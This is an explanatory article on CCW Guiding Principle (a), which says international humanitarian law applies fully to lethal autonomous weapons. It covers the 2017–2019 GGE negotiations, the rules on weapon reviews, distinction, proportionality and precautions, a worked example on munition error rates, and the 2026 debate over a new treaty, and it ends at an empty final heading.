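# CCW Guiding Principle (a): international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons

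## What the principle says and how states agreed on it

Guiding Principle (a) is the first of eleven principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems that the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed in Geneva in November 2019. In it, the parties affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, as it does to all others. They agreed on little else, and some cite the principle as a reason no new treaty is needed, while others see it as a starting point for one.

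International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. The limits apply whatever their reasons for fighting, so an aggressor and its victim owe the same duties to civilians, prisoners and the wounded. Most of the rules are in treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. Others are customary rules, which bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty that contains them. The main rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions, which require parties to aim only at military targets, not to cause excessive civilian harm, and to take feasible care to avoid civilian harm.

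The CCW, a 1980 treaty, is part of that law. It has 128 parties, which its texts call High Contracting Parties. Most of its rules about weapons are in its protocols, each of which bans or restricts a particular kind, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The parties can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them.

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), or autonomous weapon for short, can identify, select and engage a target without a human intervening. A person still decides whether to switch it on and where to send it, but its sensors and software determine what it strikes and when.

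Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that informal meetings of experts discussed such weapons under the CCW from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. According to *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a page from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group's members are all the High Contracting Parties rather than a panel of specialists, and other states, international organisations, campaigners and academics may attend. The group works by consensus, meaning that it adopts a text only if no party objects, so any text had to be acceptable to Russia, the United States, Austria and Brazil alike. Acheson (2019), in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, a campaigners' bulletin on the talks, called this "an absolute veto" for every state over every decision.

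### The wording

Principle (a) states that "international humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons systems ...".

"Continues" means that, in the parties' view, international humanitarian law already applied to autonomous weapons before they agreed on the principle. The principle therefore creates no new duty. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a crowd of civilians would break the rule of distinction even if nobody had written the principle.

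The word "fully" means that no state may argue that a rule written with human gunners in mind binds it only in part, or only by analogy, when software picks the target. But rules can apply fully to a case and still leave it unclear what they require. Much of the later dispute comes from confusing whether the law applies with whether its requirements are clear.

The group had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, but it did not need one for principle (a), which covers "all weapons systems". The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that some delegations considered a working definition essential, while others thought the lack of one should not hold up the talks. Delegations also discussed whether the subject included close-in defence systems, which already fire on incoming targets by themselves within set parameters. If IHL covers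 every weapon, principle (a) holds wherever states draw the line between automatic and autonomous.

The word "potential" also helped states with different views accept the principle. In 2018, some delegations insisted that existing weapons were not under discussion, while others insisted that autonomous weapons already existed. A state can accept the principle without taking a side on this or agreeing that anyone should build such weapons.

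"Development" is the hardest word in the principle to interpret, because IHL mostly governs conduct in war, and an engineer who writes targeting software in peacetime is not carrying out an attack. The main duty at that stage is legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks, obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A few weapons treaties, such as the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, also forbid development, but none does so for autonomous weapons as such. IHL therefore regulates development much less than it regulates attacks.

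Several military powers are not parties to Additional Protocol I, and for them even this is less certain. Principle (e) repeats the review duty almost word for word, but opens with "In accordance with States' obligations under international law". Richard Moyes discusses those words in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), published by Article 36, a British non-profit that works for public scrutiny of weapons and shares its name with the treaty provision. He reads them as tying the duty to its source in the treaty and avoiding any suggestion that the whole duty is customary law, binding on all states.

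### From ten "possible" principles to eleven

Principle (a) predates the list of guiding principles that it heads. Digital Watch gives it, in nearly the same words, as the first conclusion of the GGE's November 2017 report. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that the High Contracting Parties welcomed the GGE's conclusions later that month.

The GGE met in April and August 2018, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, and compiled the points on which delegations had converged. Its UN report lists ten of them, lettered (a) to (j), under the heading "Possible Guiding Principles". The sentence on IHL comes first.

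The 2019 session, chaired by Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, started from that list. According to *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the group dropped the word "possible" and added one principle, on the interaction between humans and machines. Principle (a) stayed the same. The new principle became (c), and the old (c) to (j) became (d) to (k).

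States disagreed over the new principle, (c). Most wanted a reference to human control over weapons. According to Acheson, the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to any mention of it, and the last meeting ran until 3:08 a.m. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin say that "human control" was removed as a stand-alone phrase from the final report because the US delegation insisted. Principle (c) refers to "human–machine interaction", which may take various forms and should ensure that the use of the weapons complies with the law.

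The High Contracting Parties endorsed the eleven principles at their meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019 and annexed the text to their report. In the same decision, recorded in the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), they told the GGE to take the principles into account in its further work and allowed it to develop them.

Under the other ten principles, humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, interact with the machines in ways that ensure compliance with the law, and remain accountable through a human chain of command. States must review new weapons, guard them against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation, and assess and reduce their risks. States should also avoid treating machines as persons, protect peaceful uses of autonomous technology, and consider how the technology might help uphold the law. The final principle is that the CCW is an appropriate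 framework for the subject.

### What kind of commitment it is

The eleven principles are a political agreement, and no state signed or ratified them. A state that ignored principle (g), on risk assessments, would not break international law for that reason alone. The lack of binding force matters less for principle (a), because IHL binds states whether or not they accept the principles.

An introductory paragraph qualifies the whole list. In it, the group noted "the potential challenges" that the technology poses to IHL and affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". This reservation can hardly be meant to reopen whether IHL applies. It leaves everything else open, including a treaty, so that no state could later claim that another had settled for the principles. In 2019 Gjorgjinski drew on the reference to challenges to add an agenda item on the difficulties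 autonomous weapons might create for IHL, and the argument about whether the law suffices took place largely under that item.

States and observers do not fully agree on what the principles are meant to guide. When there were ten principles, the European Union said in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, that their purpose is to guide how states act, and it encouraged governments to take them into account in national policy. Moyes reads them more narrowly, as guidance for further talks rather than the intended product of those talks. The wording supports his reading, since the introductory paragraph says that international law and ethics "should guide the continued work of the Group". In practice the principles have been used more loosely. Moyes notes that France and Germany presented the same eleven principles as a political declaration through their Alliance for Multilateralism.

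### Why no state objected

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, answered the legal question behind principle (a) long before the GGE existed. In 1996 it gave the General Assembly an advisory opinion on whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court held that IHL applies to nuclear weapons, even though most of its rules are older than those weapons. It said that the law of armed conflict applies to all kinds of weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future", and that exempting new ones would contradict the humanitarian character of the rules. The nuclear powers had not asked for an exemption, and the Court quoted Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, each of which accepted that the law of armed conflict governs nuclear weapons.

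Agreement that the law applied to nuclear weapons left wide disagreement about what it forbade. The Court found their use generally contrary to the law, but could not say whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that paragraph of the opinion, which passed on the president's casting vote. An advisory opinion does not bind states, but the passage on past, present and future weapons has become a common way of stating the law. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's working draft of an instrument on autonomous weapons, repeats the phrase almost unchanged.

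The Court also relied on the Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Under the clause, in cases that no treaty covers, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles of international law derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Versions of it appear in Additional Protocol I and in the preamble of the CCW. At the least, it means that treaties do not allow something merely by failing to mention it, so a state cannot argue that autonomous weapons escape the law because no treaty names them.

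Some read the clause more broadly. Human Rights Watch (2019) told the GGE that it sets a moral baseline for new technologies, which fully autonomous weapons would fail to meet because a machine cannot bring compassion or human judgement to a decision to use force. It also argued that widespread opposition among experts and the public shows that these weapons go against public conscience. On this reading, the clause alone could make a weapon unlawful. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether it can. Only some delegations took up the argument, and Principle (a) requires only the more modest reading.

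A rule with this history is easy to affirm, but the two camps also had their own reasons for wanting it in writing. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), delegations reaffirmed that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems. Some thought that autonomous weapons could pose uncertainties and challenges for IHL, while others thought the current law sufficient to deal with any challenge.

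Austria, Brazil and Chile, which in 2018 proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, see IHL as the minimum protection that a treaty should build on. Until a treaty exists, IHL is the main legal restraint on autonomous weapons in war, so denying that it applied would have meant giving up that protection. The case for new rules rests partly on the fear that autonomous weapons will make existing rules harder to obey.

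Opponents of a treaty needed the principle at least as much as supporters did, since a state that claimed its autonomous weapons lay outside the law would have given supporters a strong argument for new law. Opponents could also use the principle to argue against a treaty. The 2018 United Nations report records their reasoning that no further legal measures are needed because IHL is fully applicable to these weapons. That conclusion also requires the premise that existing law is sufficient. The premise appears in the 2019 United Nations summary, which describes IHL as "fully applicable and sufficient", but in principle (a) the parties agreed only that IHL applies.

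Because the text needed consensus, states dropped a requirement of human control, which would have obliged some governments to change how they design or use weapons. They could all accept the sentence on IHL because it did not require any government to make changes.

### The charge that it adds nothing

Moyes objects mainly that the line "adds nothing", since anyone can take for granted that IHL governs weapons that armed forces use in hostilities. No state had argued otherwise, either in the informal meetings or in the GGE. Many had said so in their statements, and he suspects they were relieved to have something indisputable to say. Setting out where and when different bodies of law apply would have taken them much longer and risked opening new disputes.

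He is right about the legal content, but the affirmation may still have been useful, because states do not always make it so readily. In June 2017 another UN expert group, on the security of information technology, ended without a report. Cuba had objected, among other things, to saying that IHL applies in that field, which it thought would legitimise war there. That November the CCW parties, including Cuba, welcomed conclusions that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. A government that later claimed a gap in the law for its new weapon would have to explain away its earlier agreement. The affirmation therefore has some value, although nobody was claiming such a gap at the time.

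Later work in the GGE supported his charge that the assertion had become "a comfortable mantra". In 2020 the next chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, wrote a paper on the points that recurred in states' written contributions. SIPRI's list of six such points begins with the application of IHL. The paper still listed the type and extent of human involvement as a matter for further work.

The other half of the criticism is that the principle leaves out human rights law. IHL applies only in armed conflict. When police officers use a weapon against a suspect, or guards use one at a border in peacetime, human rights law applies instead. It is much stricter, and broadly allows officials to kill only where that is unavoidable to protect life. Principle (a) refers to "all weapons systems" without adding "in armed conflict". Moyes objects that it therefore looks comprehensive while in effect it narrows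 the debate to the battlefield. The other ten principles don't mention human rights law by name either.

However, the introductory paragraph refers to international law as a whole and mentions the UN Charter and IHL "in particular". Principles (c) and (d) require compliance with "applicable international law", which includes human rights law wherever that applies. The CCW is a treaty about war, and its scope, as the parties amended it in 2001, excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A political text also could not displace human rights obligations by leaving them out. The Court held in the same 1996 opinion that the main treaty on civil and political rights stays in force in wartime, although IHL then determines which killings count as arbitrary.

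These answers show that the principle takes nothing away from human rights law, but not that leaving that law out was harmless or accidental. The chair's summary of 2019 records "a range of views" on whether human rights law was relevant to the group's work, and Acheson observed that the report from that August night mentioned neither human rights nor human dignity. IHL does not govern an autonomous gun on a peacetime border, though a reader who takes "all weapons systems" literally would suppose that it does. Principle (a) does not specify which law applies instead.

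## What existing law requires of those who use an autonomous weapon

In an armed conflict, IHL binds people and the states or armed groups they act for. If a munition hits a bus, the officer who launched it may have broken the law, but the munition has not. In its rolling text of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS wrote that IHL imposes obligations "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". Article 57 of Additional Protocol I likewise places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

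The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote IHL, examines the main rules in detail in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. It published the paper in October 2025 and reissued it with small edits in March 2026. For most duties, the paper cites both an article of Additional Protocol I and a numbered rule from the ICRC's study of customary law. The ICRC wants a new treaty, and some governments read the existing rules less strictly than it does.

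An autonomous weapon's sensors compare what they detect with a target profile, a general description such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. Most of the legal difficulties arise because a user who relies on this process does not choose, and probably will not know, which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

### Legal review before fielding

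Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon's use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can approve a weapon with restrictions. For example, a reviewer can approve a munition for use against ships but not near civilian traffic.

The reviewer of an autonomous weapon needs to know what will set it off, as well as what happens when it strikes, which is the main concern with an artillery shell. The ICRC argues that people must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon functions, since otherwise nobody can judge its normal or expected use. It also holds that states must repeat the review after any modification that alters the weapon's function or effects, including changes from machine learning. On that view, a state could hardly review a weapon that keeps learning in flight, because the weapon would have changed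 since the review by the time it struck.

Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the result. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already lead states to many of the limits it wants in a treaty. It does not think reviews are enough, partly because states disagree about what the existing rules require.

### Weapons that are unlawful by nature

Article 35(2) and customary Rule 70 ban weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The ban protects combatants as well as civilians. Whether a weapon is banned under these rules depends on what it does to the human body, which autonomy seldom affects. A fragmentation warhead causes the same wounds whether a gunner or software picks the target.

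The ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature matters more for autonomous weapons. Customary Rule 71 forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I applies the same tests to attacks. The ICRC puts opaque systems in this category because, if nobody can understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, its user launches it without knowing what it will hit. The ICRC especially doubts the lawfulness of weapons that rely on machine learning and whose functioning can change during an attack, and of complex swarms, whose members may together behave in ways that nobody programmed.

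The effect of requiring users to explain a system depends on what "explain" means. Engineers often cannot trace why an image-recognition network labelled a particular picture a tank, so requiring that kind of explanation would rule out a great deal of modern software. Many systems would pass if it were enough to know from testing how they perform in given conditions. The ban concerns a weapon's normal or expected uses, not one particular attack. On the ICRC's reading, users must be able to comply with IHL in all of those uses. A munition that sometimes mistakes buses for tanks might therefore fail if its expected uses include busy roads, but pass if the state intends it only for places without buses. Even if a weapon passes, using it in a particular attack may still be unlawful.

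### The rules on each attack

Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Lawyers disagree about whether one launch that leads to six strikes over three hours is one attack or six, and about whether an attack begins at launch or when the sensors find a match. The ICRC treats each engagement of a specific target as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that only people can make the legal assessments, and that after activation the weapon selects targets without them. Similarly, several duties in the CCW's amended protocol on mines apply when soldiers lay a mine, before it explodes.

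The commander must therefore be satisfied at launch that every strike that might follow would be lawful, anywhere in the search area and at any time while the weapon is operating. The commander must also take into account any change of circumstances that he or she could reasonably foresee.

**Distinction** (Articles 48 and 52, Rules 1 and 7) confines attacks to combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank will usually meet that test, but a civilian lorry meets it only while the enemy is using it, for instance to carry soldiers to the front. A sensor that matches shapes may not tell that lorry from a similar one full of people fleeing. The ICRC concludes that compliance is difficult, if not impossible,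 unless the targets are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

People are even harder to identify as lawful targets than objects, because their protection can depend on their intent. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection from attack while doing so if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell the weapons. Article 41 and Rule 47 protect soldiers who surrender or whose wounds leave them defenceless, but the law sets no single sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It adds that using them at scale when they cannot recognise surrender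 may breach Article 40, which bans fighting so as to leave no survivors.

Part of that conclusion depends on current technology and would be weaker if sensors could recognise surrender as well as soldiers can. The rest would still hold, because the user cannot know at launch the legal status of whoever will trigger the strike.

**Proportionality** (Article 51(5)(b), Rule 14) forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. With an autonomous weapon, both the harm and the advantage can change between launch and strike, because civilians may move toward or away from the target and the course of the battle may change the military value of hitting it.

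The rules on **precautions** (Article 57, Rules 15 to 21) require constant care to spare civilians. Most of the specific duties require only what is feasible, meaning practically possible given humanitarian and military considerations.

| Duty | Source | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that targets are military objectives | Art. 57(2)(a)(i), Rule 16 | The user has to find out what else in the area could match the target profile |
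| Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | Art. 57(2)(a)(ii), Rule 17 | The user may have to prefer a weapon that a person can stop |
| Assess whether the expected harm is excessive | Art. 57(2)(a)(iii), Rule 18 | The assessment covers every strike that might follow the launch |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Art. 57(2)(b), Rule 19 | Someone needs a view of the area and a way to switch the weapon off |
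| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Art. 57(2)(c), Rule 20 | The user may not know where the strike will fall |
| Among targets of similar value, pick the one least dangerous to civilians | Art. 57(3), Rule 21 | The user has to build the choice into the target profile and search area |

A self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy these duties, in the ICRC's view. Nor does the weapon's speed excuse users for omitting a precaution if they could feasibly have used another weapon that would have allowed it.

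### A worked example: three hours over a road

The numbers in this example are invented. A commander wants to destroy an armoured unit moving through an area with roads. She can launch a salvo of loitering munitions, small drones that circle until their sensors find a match and then dive into it. During their three-hour search, 200 civilian vehicles will pass, and the munitions will mistake 1% of these for armoured vehicles.

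The expected number of wrongful engagements is 200 × 0.01 = 2. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If ten armoured vehicles also pass and the munitions hit them all, two of the twelve expected strikes, or one in six, hit civilian vehicles, even though the manufacturer can truthfully say that the weapon ignores 99% of civilian vehicles.

Before launch, the commander must judge whether the attack is indiscriminate. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to engage a certain type of military vehicle, such as troop carriers. If the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, the ICRC regards the attack as indiscriminate. An indiscriminate attack is unlawful regardless of the target's military value.

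The ICRC's reading fits the wording better than treating the two cars as expected incidental harm, to be weighed against the destruction of ten armoured vehicles. Incidental harm normally means harm to people and things affected by a strike on something else, and here the munition aims at the civilian car itself. But taken to its limit, the ICRC's reading would forbid any weapon with imperfect sensors wherever civilians might appear, and human pilots also misidentify vehicles at a rate their commanders can foresee. At some point an error becomes so unlikely that nobody could reasonably expect it.

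IHL does not define that point. No article or customary rule sets a maximum error rate for machines or for people. If the munitions misidentified only 0.1% of civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrongful strikes would fall to 0.2 and the chance of at least one to about 18%. The commander could use these figures as evidence but would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable. The legal tests use words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and the ICRC argues that the definitions of a combatant and a military objective are hard to reduce to a formula.

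She also has to ask where the 1% comes from. If it comes from trials in clear daylight, the rate at dusk might be 5%, which would mean ten wrongful strikes. The errors may also not be independent. If the sensor mistakes one common model of lorry for a troop carrier, the munitions may attack every lorry of that model that passes.

The duty to take precautions may settle the matter even if these questions remain open. The commander could cut the search to half an hour, during which about 33 civilian vehicles would pass, or wait until the road is closed to traffic. She could use a munition that sends pictures to an operator who confirms each target. If any of these steps is feasible and would reduce the harm, Article 57 requires her to take it, whatever the error rate. If the enemy is jamming the video link, an operator's confirmation may not be feasible, and she would have to rely on the other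 steps.

Now suppose she launches, and halfway through the attack a nearby town begins to evacuate, sending 400 more civilian vehicles down the road instead of the 100 she expected. The munitions work exactly as before, but the expected number of further wrongful strikes has risen from one to four. Under Article 57(2)(b), she must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If she has a live view of the road and a working off switch, she has to use them. Otherwise she cannot stop the attack, and the legal question is whether her decision to launch was lawful. If an evacuation was reasonably foreseeable, she should have allowed for it then.

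For this reason the ICRC says that designers need to give users a way to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. Without this, the weapon needs a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose.

### How UNIDIR presents such cases

Governments can practise this kind of reasoning on cases from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Its *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes fictional battles on land, at sea and in the air, each followed by legal questions. UNODA (2026) lists four workshops on the scenarios for delegates during the GGE session that began on 31 August.

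A scenario called Land-102 resembles the road search. The state Alpha wants to destroy a supply convoy belonging to its enemy, Beta, before the convoy reaches a more populated area. It contains two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries specialised munitions or air-defence components, but Alpha does not know which. Civilians are using the same road, it is getting dark, and cloud will soon degrade the sensors.

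Participants choose a task for the autonomous weapon, such as attacking the escort or finding the disguised vehicle, and then change the conditions, for example by making Alpha's surveillance clear, intermittent or contradictory. They discuss what the weapon would classify as a target, whether it could detect a drop in its own performance, and whether the proportionality assessment would still hold immediately before the strike. Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask whether the weapon would be at least as reliable, in legal terms, as a non-autonomous one with the same effect. That comparison is useful where the law sets no numerical threshold, but a weapon could be better than the alternative and still break the rules.

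The compendium deliberately offers no legal conclusions, but on the ICRC's reading, the conclusions would probably differ between the two tasks. The armoured escorts are military by nature. The disguised vehicle is a military objective only because of its cargo, so a target profile based on its shape would also match civilian vehicles.

### The same munitions over an empty sea

Suppose the commander sends the same salvo, with the same 1% error rate, against a warship in a stretch of sea with no civilian vessels. The expected number of wrongful strikes on civilians is now zero, because the munitions have nothing civilian to misidentify. A warship is military by nature, and it will almost certainly still be a military objective three hours later. Its appearance and movement also make it easier to tell from a merchant ship than a troop carrier is from a lorry. The ICRC reports that armed forces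 today typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and under human supervision.

The commander still has to establish that the sea is empty and will stay empty for three hours, which is much easier far from shipping lanes. The law also protects the ship if it surrenders, and a hospital ship if one comes to collect survivors. Similar questions arise on land, even where there are no civilians. In another UNIDIR scenario, an assault on mountain trenches far from any settlement, participants consider whether a weapon working in fog could recognise wounded soldiers or a small medical post.

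The sources of law differ slightly at sea. Under Article 49(3), the Protocol's rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land and leave the law of naval warfare largely unchanged. Distinction, proportionality and precautions also apply to ships, but through custom and the older naval rules.

### Responsibility afterwards

Suppose the commander launched over the road and the munitions destroyed two civilian cars. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do (Article 91, Rule 149). If the attack violated IHL, the state owes reparation (Rule 150), and nobody has to prove that an individual committed a crime.

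Criminal responsibility requires more. Individuals are criminally responsible for the war crimes they commit (Rule 151), but under Article 85 an attack on civilians is a grave breach only if the attacker acted wilfully. A commander who had good reason to think the road was empty made a mistake, but one who had read test results predicting two strikes on civilian cars would be much more likely to be convicted, though conviction would not be certain. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

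Superiors are also responsible if they order war crimes (Rule 152), or if they knew or had reason to know that subordinates were committing them and did not take the measures in their power to stop or punish them (Article 86(2), Rule 153).

States must investigate alleged war crimes by their own forces (Rule 158). After an autonomous strike, investigators need a record of what the sensors detected and what the software matched it to, which they will have only if the designers made the system keep one. The GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025 calls for internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents.

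### Why "fully" does not mean the same for every state

Under Principle (a), international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, but a state's obligations depend partly on which treaties it has joined. States that have joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, may use an autonomous weapon that scatters small munitions only if the weapon meets strict conditions, such as containing fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a single object. Other states have only the general rules to follow for such weapons.

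Additional Protocol I divides states in the same way. Türkiye, the United States, India and Israel are not parties to it. On 4 September 2026, hours before the GGE adopted its final report, Türkiye's delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that paragraphs of the text containing the word "must" reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. She named the paragraph on legal reviews in particular. She added that Türkiye's acceptance of the text did not mean that it regarded these formulations as settled customary law. She also said that the references to human judgement and control set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

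The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had already taken such concerns into account. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the previous day's meeting, records him saying that he had amended several paragraphs to reflect states' varying obligations.

A statement of this kind cannot release a state from customary law. If distinction is a customary rule, as the International Court of Justice indicated in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it binds Türkiye whatever its delegate said. The statement matters most for legal reviews, because the ICRC traces the duty to conduct them to Article 36 alone, while it cites a matching customary rule for nearly every treaty rule on attacks. States outside the Protocol may still carry out reviews as a matter of policy, as the United States has done since the 1970s.

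The rules on attacks also differ between parties to Additional Protocol I and other states. When it is doubtful whether an object normally used by civilians has become a military objective, Article 52(3) of the Protocol requires parties to presume that it has not. For other states, the ICRC describes a looser duty to assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. The ICRC's list of customary rules is not itself binding, and the US government criticised the method behind it in 2006.

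Even parties to the Protocol read it differently. Ten of them, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that states should assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. A commander from one of those states might weigh the destruction of all ten armoured vehicles against the total harm to civilians on the road. The ICRC would allow that only if the strikes formed part of one concerted and limited operation, and would otherwise have her justify each strike separately. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that many disputes over how IHL applies to autonomous weapons are long-standing disagreements about the law that the new weapons intensify.

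## Whether existing law is enough or a new treaty is needed

Governments that accept principle (a) disagree about whether existing international humanitarian law is enough for autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States think it is, though for different reasons. Austria, the ICRC and many others want a legally binding instrument, either a treaty or a new CCW protocol. The CCW's parties had to decide what to do next at the Review Conference in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules.

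### The case for relying on existing law

Most rules of IHL do not mention any technology, and the rule of distinction covered bombers and guided missiles without amendment. People who think existing law is enough see the remaining work as applying the rules well, through testing, training and legal review. They can add that a state willing to break the present rules would probably break new ones too.

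Russia's delegate took this position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the week after the GGE adopted its final report. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he said that IHL applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions or prohibitions. He called human control important for compliance but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

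One reply is that IHL has always included rules for specific weapons as well as general rules. The CCW exists because states thought the general rules were not enough for certain weapons. Another is that rules can be neutral about technology only because they leave much to the user's judgement, and an autonomous weapon changes when the user makes that judgement and with what information. For example, the duty to take feasible precautions applies to a munition that searches for three hours, but it does not specify how long a commander may let the munition search.

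In *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States tried to describe in detail what applying the law well would involve. They reproduced all eleven guiding principles, affirmed again that IHL applies fully, and listed prohibitions drawn from existing law. Engineers must not design a weapon to attack civilians, a weapon whose incidental harm would always be excessive, or autonomous functions to carry out attacks for which the human command would not be responsible. They must develop weapons so that users can anticipate and control the effects, as far as distinction and proportionality require.

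The good practices, which follow the prohibitions, include testing in realistic conditions, training operators to understand a system's limits, and reporting incidents that may involve violations. States can reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation. They can also fit self-destruct mechanisms and counter automation bias, operators' tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

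Campaigners for a treaty want many of the same limits. The two camps agree more on what a careful army would do than on whether the law should require it. The six governments wrote only that risk-reducing measures "can include" these limits, and that the parties "intend to" put the practices into effect "as appropriate". A state could launch a weapon with no time limit and still act consistently with this text, unless an existing rule forbade that particular attack.

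Opponents of a treaty also argue that autonomy may spare civilians. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the US delegation told the GGE that a main challenge is how to use the technology for humanitarian benefit, and cited principle (h), on using it to uphold the law. Russia's delegate made a similar point in 2026. The idea is plausible, because software does not fire out of fear or anger, which even Human Rights Watch counts as an advantage, and a munition that can recognise a warship may hit fewer bystanders than one that cannot.

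This objection is serious against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but weaker against a treaty that permits the beneficial uses. Even a narrower treaty could cause humanitarian harm, though, if it prohibited an autonomous weapon when the only available alternative was less accurate.

The last argument is that early bans rest on guesses about what machines will be able to do. Human Rights Watch agreed in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but argued that the stakes justified acting without certainty. The weapons have since become less hypothetical. The Straits Times reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) that armies had used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, pointed to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

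Predictions about how autonomous weapons will perform are still risky, and supporters of a ban have made some too. Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that the weapons would run on pre-programmed algorithms, which cope badly with complex and unpredictable situations. Machine learning has already made that description outdated. A ban justified only by the current weaknesses of software would lose its justification if the software improved.

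### Why Russia and the United States are not making the same argument

At the September 2026 meeting, the US delegate asked for more time to work out how existing IHL rules apply to autonomous weapons, and when and how states should review systems that they have modified. The delegate also suggested subgroups of legal and technical experts, and voluntary exchanges about states' own practice. This request for years of further work suggests that the United States does not think the rules are already clear. It holds that the right rules exist and that states should clarify them together, in guidelines rather than a treaty. In a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) had likewise spoken of "advancing shared understandings" and urged other states to endorse the Draft Articles, a text based on IHL that it and its allies had put forward.

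Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion, and its objection to new rules is not specific to autonomous weapons. Later in the same meeting, its delegate also rejected new rules on explosive weapons in populated areas, arguing that existing law is sufficient and the problem is whether parties comply with it. That reasoning would rule out almost any proposal for new IHL. It is also hard to reconcile with Russia's decision to join CCW protocols that add specific rules on mines and lasers.

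The Russian Foreign Ministry also cited the guiding principles as confirming that the CCW is the "only optimal" place to discuss autonomous weapons. But principle (k) describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others.

The United States can answer the case for a treaty by arguing that common guidelines would narrow disagreements about what the law requires, although a state could abandon such guidelines without breaking the law. Russia can't make this argument about human control, because it wants each state to settle the matter for itself.

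### What the general rules leave open

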